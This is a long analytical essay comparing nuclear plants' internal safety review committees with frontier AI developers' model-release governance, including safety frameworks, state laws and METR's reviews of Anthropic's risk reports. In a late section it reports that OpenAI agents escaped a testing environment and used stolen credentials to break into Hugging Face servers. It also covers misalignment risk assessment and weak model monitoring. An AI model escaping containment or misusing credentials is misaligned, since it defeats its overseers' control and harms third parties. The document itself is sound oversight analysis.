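The most convincing explanation for why the offsite board missed the problem is filtered information together with this shared belief. Production pressure led managers to leave the boric acid in place, and staff cuts made their subordinates less likely to object. The board needed the original evidence and someone who knew what the colour of the deposits meant.

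### Repairs to the review system

FENOC's managers presented their findings at the August 2002 meeting. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Public Meeting* (2002), Grobe opened the meeting by saying that cracked metal and corrosive acid were familiar problems, and that the real cause of the damage was that the company had let the corrosion continue for years. Myers said the company was humbled and embarrassed.

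The company had hired Darrell Eisenhut, a former NRC official, to assess the offsite board. Myers told the meeting that the company would probably make some changes, but did not say what Eisenhut had found. The company was still considering whether to bring board members to the plant during shutdowns to see how programs such as the boric acid inspections worked in practice, which was a sensible response to the board's record.

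FENOC also set up a restart overview panel to advise its senior executives on whether the plant was ready to run again. The panel included industry experts, a manager from another company's plant and Gere Witt, the administrator of Davis-Besse's home county. Witt represented people who would be affected by an accident and could ask questions that a retired nuclear executive might not think of.

Another member, Jack Martin, was apparently John B. Martin of the offsite board, who had helped assess the management failures for the company's first investigation in April 2002. His knowledge of the plant was useful, but the offsite board had also missed the problem, so its members were poorly placed to judge why.

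Other changes dealt more directly with the filtering. The plant manager or another senior manager would chair the corrective action review board, and the plant would treat repeated problems as significant. A new engineering assessment board would check the quality of engineers' work. FENOC's other plants already had such a board, and Myers considered it better than the ISEG it had replaced at one of them. The company also planned to give safety more weight in its bonuses, and it appointed a vice president for oversight.

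NRC inspectors studied some of these efforts between March and December 2003 and found one flaw that resembled the original problem. To judge whether the plant's safety culture was good enough for a restart, managers rated a long list of attributes, and the company at first planned to take a simple average of the ratings. The inspectors pointed out that minor strengths could mask a serious weakness, and the company replaced the method.

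Overall, the NRC (2004) concluded that the changes had improved the safety culture. But in a November 2003 survey, several important departments gave more negative answers to some questions than they had in March, so the agency kept the matter open on its restart checklist. The inspectors also watched a meeting of the offsite board, but none of their seven main conclusions was about the board.

The NRC allowed the plant to restart in 2004 and continued extra inspections until 2009. During that time, it reviewed 20 assessments of the plant by outside organisations. The agency fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, and the company paid another $28 million in a settlement with the Department of Justice, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*.

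The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* reports that the task force made 51 recommendations and that senior managers endorsed all but two. Two of the 51, from the chapter on the plant's own oversight, were that NRC inspectors look at the influence of schedules on shutdown work, and at old problems and deferred modifications. Neither concerned the offsite board or the onsite committee. In January 2005, less than three years after the discovery, the NRC let Nuclear Management Company stop using its offsite committees for independent review.

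### Whether a better board would have found the cavity

To find the cavity, someone had to clean the centre of the reactor vessel head and examine the metal. No board could do that in a meeting, so the useful question is whether a better board could have made the plant do it in time.

What the review bodies could have seen depends partly on when the leak became detectable. In May 2002, FENOC concluded in its *Root Cause Analysis of the Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* (2002) that inadequate inspection of the head had prevented early detection. The NRC task force thought the plant should have used the lessons from the damaged valve to find the corrosion by spring 2000 at the latest.

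A later report by the consulting firm Exponent gave a different timeline for the leak. FENOC commissioned the report for an insurance claim that required it to show the damage was sudden and unforeseeable, so the company had a financial reason to prefer a late start. When the NRC demanded an explanation, FENOC's president replied in *Response to Demand for Information* (Hagan, 2007) that the company did not endorse that part of the report. Hagan wrote that the plant would have detected leaking nozzles before the 2000 shutdown if it had followed its boric acid program. The iron oxide on the filters in 1999 supports this view, although it does not establish how large the cavity was then.

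Inspectors might not have seen all the damage even on a clean head. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the smaller area of corrosion, at another nozzle, seemed to have started beneath the surface, so inspectors might need ultrasonic or electrical tests to find such damage. But fresh deposits on a clean head would have indicated a leaking nozzle and given the plant a reason to do those tests.

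In July 1999, a more sceptical board could have asked for the laboratory results on the filters, which pointed to a steam leak. It could then have recommended a full inspection of the head at the next shutdown. The plant would have had nine months to prepare, perhaps enough time to cut the access openings.

The best opportunity was in April 2000, when a board member at the plant that week could have watched the videotape and asked why the acid was red when no flange had been found leaking. The member would have needed some knowledge of corrosion, because the senior manager who watched the same tape did not stop the restart. Even a board with a metallurgist, as Constellation's later rules required, could have failed to see the head if its specialists came only between shutdowns. The board would also have had to persuade an executive to keep the reactor shut down until the head was clean.

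By autumn 2001 the acid had probably already done most of its damage to the steel. A board that compared the company's letters with the videotapes might still have stopped the false statements, and the NRC would then probably have shut the plant down by 31 December, about seven weeks before it actually stopped. Those weeks mattered because nobody knew how long the liner would hold.

An offsite board that met twice a year and relied on the plant's presentations would probably have missed the cavity even with better members. A board that sent a corrosion specialist to the April 2000 shutdown, with access to the tapes and the cleaning crew, would have had a good chance of finding the leak.

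## What the committees caught and missed at other plants

Investigators went to Davis-Besse because something had gone badly wrong there, so its history is weak evidence of how review bodies usually perform. Records from other plants include some successes. The fullest records come from Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut whose owner rebuilt its review bodies in the late 1990s under NRC oversight.

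### Two problems at Millstone

In November 1995, Northeast Nuclear Energy shut down Millstone's first reactor to refuel it. That autumn, NRC investigators found that the company's refuelling practices and its use of the cooling system for spent fuel did not match the plant's safety analysis report. The company shut down the other two reactors in February and March 1996 because of faults in safety equipment. From June, none of the three could restart without the NRC commissioners' approval, according to the agency's *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (1998).

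One of the worst conditions was in the building that handled the first reactor's liquid radioactive waste. Equipment there had leaked for years, the boundary of a sludge tank had cracked, and an overfilled tank had spilled highly radioactive material into its room. Yankee Atomic Electric Company, another nuclear company in the region, studied why the plant's own reviewers had not identified these problems or the poor control of the plant's safety analysis report. The reviewers included the offsite board (then called the Nuclear Review Board), the ISEG and the quality assurance department. The study concluded in September 1996 that management had not adequately supported them.

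Poor support is a convincing explanation for the audit group, which had only five auditors, but less so for the offsite board, whose members could have asked for photographs of the waste building. The NRC's summary of the study does not describe what the board had seen or asked about.

The committees may also have missed the waste system's decay because they usually reviewed proposals, and nobody had proposed letting the system decay. In its *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997), the NRC treated the years of neglect as a decision to change the plant, and cited the company for making that change without an evaluation under 10 CFR 50.59.

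The ISEG had no approval work and did not have to wait for proposals, but it was poor at ranking its recommendations and following them up. It also had a backlog of several hundred unreviewed items about experience at other plants.

An error at the third reactor is harder to attribute to a review body. On 10 May 1994, the company changed a procedure so that operators would close a valve on the steam-driven backup feedwater pump during some startups and shutdowns. The pump could not perform its function with the valve closed, and the technical specifications required three working pumps. In its safety evaluation, the company did not recognise that the change conflicted with the specifications. At least five times in June and December 1995, the reactor entered operating conditions that required the pump while the valve was closed.

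The reactor's 1994 specifications required the offsite board to review completed safety evaluations, so this one should have reached it. But the NRC's account of the violation does not mention the board or the onsite committee. The board may have overlooked the error, or it may never have received the evaluation. Without the minutes, it would be unfair to count the case as a miss by either body.

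### Warnings that managers did not act on

Some of Millstone's reviewers did find problems. An NRC team that inspected the plant in 1996 concluded that audits and outside reviews were generally effective at finding weaknesses in the company's programs, but that managers often responded slowly and incompletely. For example, auditors found that the procedure for handling substandard parts and conditions did nothing to ensure that staff dealt with them in a reasonable time, and the company left that weakness uncorrected for an extended period.

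A harsher joint assessment by several electricity companies concluded in July 1996 that Millstone's audits and inspections were not effective, and that the company had not acted on earlier advice about improving them. Both judgements could be right if the auditors were better at criticising procedures than at noticing the state of the equipment or getting managers to respond. That would be consistent with their finding the flaw in the procedure but missing the leaking waste system.

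The same thing happened to employees who raised concerns. In October 1996, the NRC announced that Millstone's management had already heard about every problem identified in a review of how the plant handled such concerns. The NRC said the company's own studies had been reaching similar conclusions since 1991.

In December 1997, the NRC proposed fines of $2.1 million. The largest part, $1 million, was for failing to identify and correct significant problems. If auditors document a problem and managers don't correct it, the company's own files contain much of the evidence of that failure.

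Managers had also failed to support the Nuclear Review Board when it tried to resolve the problems it did identify. It is unclear whether to count such cases as successes, because the board members did part of their job but the plant was no safer as a result.

### The inspection of February 1998

In the 1990s, the NRC used Inspection Procedure 40500 to judge how well a company found, corrected and prevented its own problems. A team used it at Millstone from 9 to 20 February 1998, when the company wanted to restart the third reactor. The inspectors interviewed staff, read procedures and examined the work of the review bodies. NRC staff also attended meetings of the offsite board, which the company had rebuilt in 1997 and renamed the Nuclear Safety Assessment Board. In April, the agency gave its commissioners its judgement of each body.

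| Body | NRC's judgement | Supporting detail |
|---|---|---|
| Plant Operations Review Committee, for the third reactor | Focused on safety and compliance | The plant dealt promptly with the issues it raised |
| Site Operations Review Committee, for the whole site | Effective at identifying potential safety issues | None |
| ISEG | Critical reviews and appropriate recommendations | Stopped work in the high-voltage switchyard |
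| Nuclear Safety Assessment Board | Probing questions and appropriate oversight | Asked for a check on whether the company had solved old problems |

The clearest catch was in the switchyard, which connects the plant to the electricity grid. The ISEG found significant faults in how the company was controlling work there and stopped the job. Under Seabrook's 1982 text, engineers could only have recommended stopping it, so the Millstone group either had more authority or had managers who backed it. The NRC does not describe the faults, so it is hard to judge how much harm the engineers prevented. Stopping work was also easier while the reactor was shut down and producing no electricity.

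The full-time ISEG also cut its backlog of items from other plants to about 40. It completed 12 independent reviews of its own plant in 1997, compared with 24 the year before, because its engineers were spending more time on the backlog.

The rebuilt offsite board included senior company managers, senior people from elsewhere in the industry, and the recovery officers, who were presumably responsible for getting the reactors ready to run. The chief executive told the board to pay more attention to Nuclear Oversight, the quality assurance department. The board's chair then asked that department's vice president to verify that the company had properly resolved several old problems. This was a good request because managers at the plant had often received findings and failed to fix the problems. The NRC's paper does not report the results of the check.

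The board also agreed that employees could now raise concerns freely enough for the plant to restart. The NRC allowed the third reactor to restart in June 1998 and reported later that year that it had been operating satisfactorily since July (NRC 1998). A better board may have helped. But the company had also replaced key managers, increased its auditors from five to 20 and accepted outside supervision under two NRC orders, so nobody can separate the board's effect from that of the other changes.

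The judgements on the two onsite committees are much weaker evidence, because the NRC names no proposal that either of them rejected or improved. It credits the third reactor's station qualified reviewers, who had taken over procedure reviews, with letting the committee concentrate on operating issues. That supports the argument FitzPatrick's operator made in 1994 for delegating such work. Like that operator, however, the NRC gives no figures on how many mistakes the new reviewers caught.

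Little Harbor Consultants, an outside firm, left a better record of its advice. The NRC had ordered the company to hire an independent overseer for its handling of employees' concerns, and the company chose Little Harbor. Between May 1997 and March 1998, the consultants made about 111 recommendations at seven public meetings. By 1 April, the company had responded to all but four. The consultants fully accepted 43 of the responses, accepted 24 but wanted to monitor the results, and needed to evaluate the other 40 further.

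The consultants did not start formally tracking the responses until 1998. An NRC team considered such tracking very important for judging whether the company's programs were working. A public list like this lets outsiders see what happened to a reviewer's advice.

### Checking a committee's approvals at D.C. Cook

In late 2000, the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan was preparing to restart its first reactor after a long shutdown. Its onsite committee held "system affirmations", presumably to confirm that each system was ready for service. According to the NRC's *D. C. Cook Nuclear Power Plant* (2000), inspectors watched some of these sessions and read the affirmation reports for four systems, including the emergency diesel generators. They also looked at the equipment.

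The inspectors found the four systems adequately lined up for the restart and reported no significant findings, so they had no apparent reason to disagree with the committee about them. The committee neither caught nor missed a problem here, which may be the most common kind of success. A committee that approves sound work has done its job, but its minutes may look the same as those of a committee that asked no questions. Comparing an approval with the equipment is a much better test than reading the minutes. The Davis-Besse auditors who praised the cleaning of the reactor head had not made that comparison.

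M. Rencheck, Cook's vice president for nuclear engineering in 2000, is apparently the Michael Rencheck who now chairs the board at Palisades during its restart, so Palisades may be drawing on experience gained at Cook.

### A study of who found the problems

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, tried to determine who finds safety problems at nuclear plants. Lochbaum (1998), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, followed ten plants from November 1996 to January 1998. The group chose one plant from each of nine classes of reactor and containment design, and a second from the largest class. For each plant, Lochbaum reviewed about 50 reports by the owner and 25 by the NRC. A nine-question checklist covered, among other things, who had found a problem, how often it had happened before and whether the repair had worked.

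The plants reported more than 200 problems. NRC inspectors had found 16 percent of them, and the companies' own tests had found 15 percent. The companies' internal auditors had found none. Lochbaum called this a serious breakdown in quality assurance.

The study sorted problems by whether they were found by NRC inspectors, quality assurance inspectors, testing, reviews of events at other plants, or some other means. It had no category for problems found by the review committees, which are separate from the auditors. If an onsite committee found a fault in a proposed modification, the engineers could correct the drawings before anyone built it, and the company would normally have had nothing to report.

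The same difficulty makes the auditors' score of zero weaker evidence against them than it appears. Auditors mostly examine programs and records, and many of their findings stay in the company's files. Lochbaum acknowledged that companies must report problems but might not report successes. Millstone's third reactor was also one of the ten, but Lochbaum did not score it because it was shut down throughout the study. The scores therefore exclude a plant where the NRC had recently credited auditors with finding weaknesses.

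Even so, the result is troubling because some of the problems had lasted for years. In 1979, General Electric warned the owner of LaSalle, an Illinois plant, that more than 100 control switches needed replacing. When one of them caused a safety problem in 1990, the owner replaced only that switch. After another faulty switch caused a pump to malfunction in late 1996, the owner had to replace nearly 1,150 more. If LaSalle's auditors covered every safety function once every two years, as the NRC recommended, they had about seven chances to check whether the owner had acted on the warning between 1982, when the plant received its operating licence, and late 1996.

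In one incident in the study, operators at Indian Point 3, in New York, started the plant with a draft procedure that nobody had reviewed or approved, so neither a committee nor a delegated engineer had a chance to catch mistakes in it. The NRC found that many valves in an important cooling system were not in the positions that the approved procedures specified. The New York Power Authority owned the plant and also ran FitzPatrick.

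### The board that advised on the Three Mile Island cleanup

On 16 March 1981, almost two years after the accident at Three Mile Island, GPU Nuclear set up a Safety Advisory Board for the cleanup of the damaged reactor. The board was meant to give management an independent, high-level appraisal of how the cleanup affected the health and safety of workers and the public. By contrast, the readiness board that GPU convened in 1978 consisted entirely of the group's own managers.

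The advisory board described its work in *Lessons Learned in the Cleanup of Three Mile Island Unit 2*. Over seven and a half years, its members reviewed the project's risk assessment, procedures, technical planning, organisation, financing and communication with the public. The Millstone 3 board's list of duties does not include financing, but financing can affect safety because a cleanup that runs short of money may leave hazardous material in place for years.

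Seven of the board's recommendations went to the NRC, which handled each as a separate generic issue, a safety question that might affect many plants. The NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* explains that the first called for more realistic assumptions about the "source term", the radioactive material that an accident could release from the reactor core. Radioactive material had not behaved during the accident as the standard methods predicted.

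When the NRC opened these issues, it agreed only to evaluate the recommendations. It has since let existing plants use a revised source term under 10 CFR 50.67. Many other researchers were working on the same question, so the board deserves only part of the credit.

The advisory board's task was easier in one respect than an ordinary offsite board's, because the damaged reactor was not producing electricity and its managers had no output to protect, although they still had a budget and a schedule. The published account also comes from the board itself, and people who describe their own advice are more likely to remember the parts that others accepted. Still, the board's recommendations to the NRC can be traced in public records.

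### Why nobody can calculate a success rate

Calculating how often a committee succeeds requires knowing how many serious faults it could have found and how many it did find, and public records supply neither number. Suppose a committee receives ten seriously flawed proposals in a year and rejects eight. The engineers revise those eight, and the only evidence of the rejections is in minutes that stay at the plant. Of the two approved proposals, one later causes a failure that the NRC investigates, and the other never causes trouble. The committee caught 80 percent of the flawed proposals, but the public record shows only the one that caused a failure.

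Investigators add to this imbalance by spending far more time on failures than on successes. No company would hold an inquiry like the one at Davis-Besse to find out why its committee had rejected a faulty valve design.

INPO probably knows more than anyone else about how well the boards work, but its reports are confidential. In December 1993, Senator Lieberman of Connecticut wrote to the NRC about a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which had found numerous differences between INPO's evaluations and the NRC's. The NRC replied that it had begun a detailed comparison of the two organisations' findings on Millstone. It also assured the senator that releases of liquid radioactive waste were a matter of concern. About two years later, it documented the deterioration of Millstone's waste system. INPO may have noticed signs of a problem that the company's reviewers missed, but a concern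 about releases does not prove that INPO knew about the leaking equipment.

NRC inspection reports are public, but inspectors may have less time to examine companies' self-assessments in future. In 2023, the NRC procedure for checking how plants find and fix problems called for a team inspection of about 250 hours every two years. A 2026 version reduced this to 64 to 81 hours every three years, cutting the yearly average by about four-fifths. The new version partly makes up for this by adding time each year to follow up selected issues. Inspectors may learn more about individual problems this way, but a team examining the whole system is more likely to notice a weak review body.

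Almost every US plant had both an onsite committee and an offsite board, so there is also no good comparison group. The six Nuclear Management Company sites that were no longer required to have an offsite committee come closest. But serious accidents are so rare that decades of operation at six sites might not reveal a difference, and any of those sites could have kept a board voluntarily.

Individual cases can still show where a review breaks down. At Millstone, reviewers missed the decay of the waste system, and managers left a weak procedure alone after auditors found it. At Indian Point 3, operators used a procedure before anyone could review it. Better-qualified board members might have helped with the waste system, but they would have made little difference to the other two problems. Millstone's managers needed a deadline for answering findings, and Indian Point 3 needed a rule against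 using a procedure without proof of approval.

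## Who decides on model releases at AI developers

Companies that build advanced AI also review their own safety decisions, but the law requires much less of them than of a nuclear licensee. Their most visible decision is whether to release a new frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its time. Before that, they decide whether to deploy the model internally, for their own staff to use in work such as programming and research. Neither step requires a federal licence like the one a reactor needs.

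OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Each has published a safety framework, a set of rules for assessing severe risks from its models and deciding how to respond.

### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

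At OpenAI, staff prepare one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reads both, judges how much risk remains, and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI publishes its findings with each frontier release. Like a nuclear plant's onsite committee, the group has an advisory role, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations.

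The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees the company's decisions on model releases. In 2024, OpenAI made it an independent committee with authority to delay launches, according to Peters in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*. Zico Kolter chaired it, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Company leaders were to brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, so it would depend on management for much of its evidence.

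Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over OpenAI's corporate structure, says the committee overseeing OpenAI's model releases belongs to the nonprofit and has a duty only to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. The group writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release. This claim warrants some caution because, under the framework, OpenAI's leadership makes the decision and the committee oversees it, so a release can go ahead unless the committee steps in.

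Both bodies still existed in late 2026. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. In October, three dismissed researchers addressed a letter to both bodies.

### Anthropic's scaling officer, board and Trust

Anthropic's rules are the most detailed of the three. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires a Risk Report on all the company's public models and some internal ones every three to six months, regardless of when models are released. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. For an internal model with significantly greater risks, it must do so within 30 days of recognising them, by which time staff may already be using the model.

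Anthropic's own experts draft the Risk Report, and colleagues look for gaps and weak methods. The draft and their comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment should continue. Because the officer has to approve such decisions, the officer could presumably block one. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two.

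After approving a report, they send it, their decisions and the internal comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the directors. The board and the Trust normally only receive this material, but they must approve the report themselves if the argument from "marginal risk" plays a major role in the case for going ahead. This argument holds that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger from other companies' models. Extra approval makes sense because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument tempting. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the reports also let Anthropic signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed.

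Outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research to a specified degree and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request a review, and it approves the choice of reviewers. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism normally arrives after the chief executive and the officer have decided. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust see the report.

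At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted report, which gives them more information than the public gets. Any employee can anonymously raise a suspected breach of the policy, and the board hears about these complaints every quarter, including those the company could not substantiate. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but it does not assess whether the company's decisions were right.

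The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The first, version 3.0, dropped a commitment to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic argued that a careful company that stopped alone might leave AI development to less careful ones. That may be true, but the change also shows how much of a voluntary framework a company can alter without anyone else's permission.

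### Google DeepMind's launch forum and council

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April. The framework identifies "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without additional safeguards. Early-warning tests show when a model is approaching one. According to Google DeepMind (2025), staff then analyse the model more broadly and decide explicitly whether the risk is acceptable.

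According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, an internal governance body must approve a safety case before a model is broadly deployed. A safety case is a documented argument that the model is safe enough. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google (2026). Products built on the models go through separate reviews.

Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of members of its senior management and of the board of its parent company, Alphabet. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Google describes the council as a complement to the launch reviews, which suggests that it considers broader questions and leaves individual releases to the forum.

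*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the Frontier Risk newsletter, welcomed the new version overall but called its governance section thin and found that the framework still relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The forum has one advantage over OpenAI's advisory group, since it approves releases instead of only advising on them. But a forum inside the company that built the model may share the developers' interest in launching it.

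| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | A planned frontier release; a model reaching the High or Critical threshold | A Risk Report every three to six months; release of a significantly more capable model | A planned model release; a model reaching a critical capability level |
| Who prepares the evidence | Staff, in reports on capabilities and safeguards | Internal experts | Staff, in tests and a safety case |
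| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Colleagues and usually some outside experts | AGI Futures Council, on broader questions |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and Trust | Launch Review forum |
| Where outsiders come in | Board committee | Board, Trust and outside reviewers | Alphabet directors on the council |
| What happens on disagreement | Leadership can reject the advice; the board committee can delay a launch | Either decision-maker can presumably withhold approval; staff can report breaches | The forum can withhold approval |
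| What the company publishes | Findings with each frontier release | Redacted Risk Reports and analyses of more capable models | Safety reports and model cards, which are short summaries |

### What the law requires of internal review

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. It must also describe the company's internal governance and use of outside assessors.

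The law lets the developer design its own review, much as the NRC's rule on technical specifications requires "review and audit" without naming a committee. A developer could therefore comply with a framework that lets its chief executive decide on releases alone. But once it has promised a particular review, skipping that review breaks the law. It can weaken the promise for the future without a regulator's prior approval if it publishes the change and the reasons for it.

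SB 53 also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and to pass those reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of such a developer's annual revenue. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 proposal for federal law, would go further than either state by requiring regular risk reports and independent evaluators.

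Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. An annual audit will usually come after the releases it covers, so its main value may be to make staff follow the process for later releases.

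The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to the public or the economy. A developer that signs the chapter agrees to decide whether those risks are acceptable before putting a model on the market, and to report its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. It must also assign responsibility for managing, monitoring and overseeing the risks at each level of the company, and must normally use independent outside evaluators.

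The code therefore covers the internal organisation of a review in more detail than California's law does, but neither requires a release committee with outside members. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company's practices align with both, has sections on deciding whether a risk is acceptable, getting input from external experts and assigning responsibility for managing risk.

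### METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report

In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued that August. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Its report also included Claude's review of this assessment, although the models being assessed were Claude models.

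Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the Risk Report's conclusion as a best guess but disagreed with much of its reasoning. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

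This disagreement matters for the next release. Safeguards that make one model safe may also make a more capable successor safe. But if the current model is safe because it cannot do much harm, the company will need a new argument once it builds a model capable of serious harm.

The reviewers also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

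Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the text, but it did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after its comments, and their conclusions stayed the same. Anthropic deserves credit for letting the criticism appear, but one published review cannot show how a company would generally use a veto, since the public might never hear of a review that it blocked.

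METR had much better access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Disagreement over a threshold can affect what a company does, because companies use thresholds to decide when to add safeguards or call in more reviewers.

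The better access made the evidence harder for anyone else to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had affected the supporting evidence. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's judgement about much of the evidence.

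### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped from a testing environment. They had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

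On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three denied this in an open letter on 8 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

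Chan (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

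OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what they had shared or which rule they had broken.

There is too little public evidence to tell which account is right. A company can have good reasons to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets and to withhold the details. But employees who work with outside evaluators need to know what they may share, and here the company and three of its safety researchers disagreed about that. The researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak as openly as before. If so, METR and OpenAI's own review bodies may learn less from staff in future, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

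California's law would not clearly protect someone in this position. It bars retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the authority to deal with it. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR among those recipients.

### Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff had received company hardware,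 workspace and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis, which removed one weakness of the October review.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legally requiring such evaluators as one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026), Amodei argued that without such evaluators the public would find it hard to trust what AI companies say about their safety. He also noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated similar steps across the industry.

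Under another of the five principles, the government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but it would have to follow a defined administrative process (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The proposal would not give the evaluators themselves the power to stop a release, but they could supply some of the evidence for the government's decision, much as resident inspectors do at a nuclear plant.

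SE Gyges (2026) had already criticised the September version in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR was too close to Anthropic, that it had too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges added that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Anthropic's policy now bars people with close personal relationships at the company, defined as family ties, romantic relationships and shared homes, from conducting its formal external reviews. This would exclude the clearest conflicts, but probably not ordinary friendships or a shared social circle.

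A law could solve the problem of authority by preventing a company from ending the evaluators' access when it dislikes the results. The law alone would not give the evaluators more staff or more distance from the companies. Six people are very few for a developer that, according to Deutscher, plans to move more than 100 additional engineers into safety work. In the September proposal, Amodei cited banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. But those supervisors answer to a public regulator, so the comparison would be much stronger if the government chose the evaluators or licensed them, as Amodei suggests for organisations that test models.

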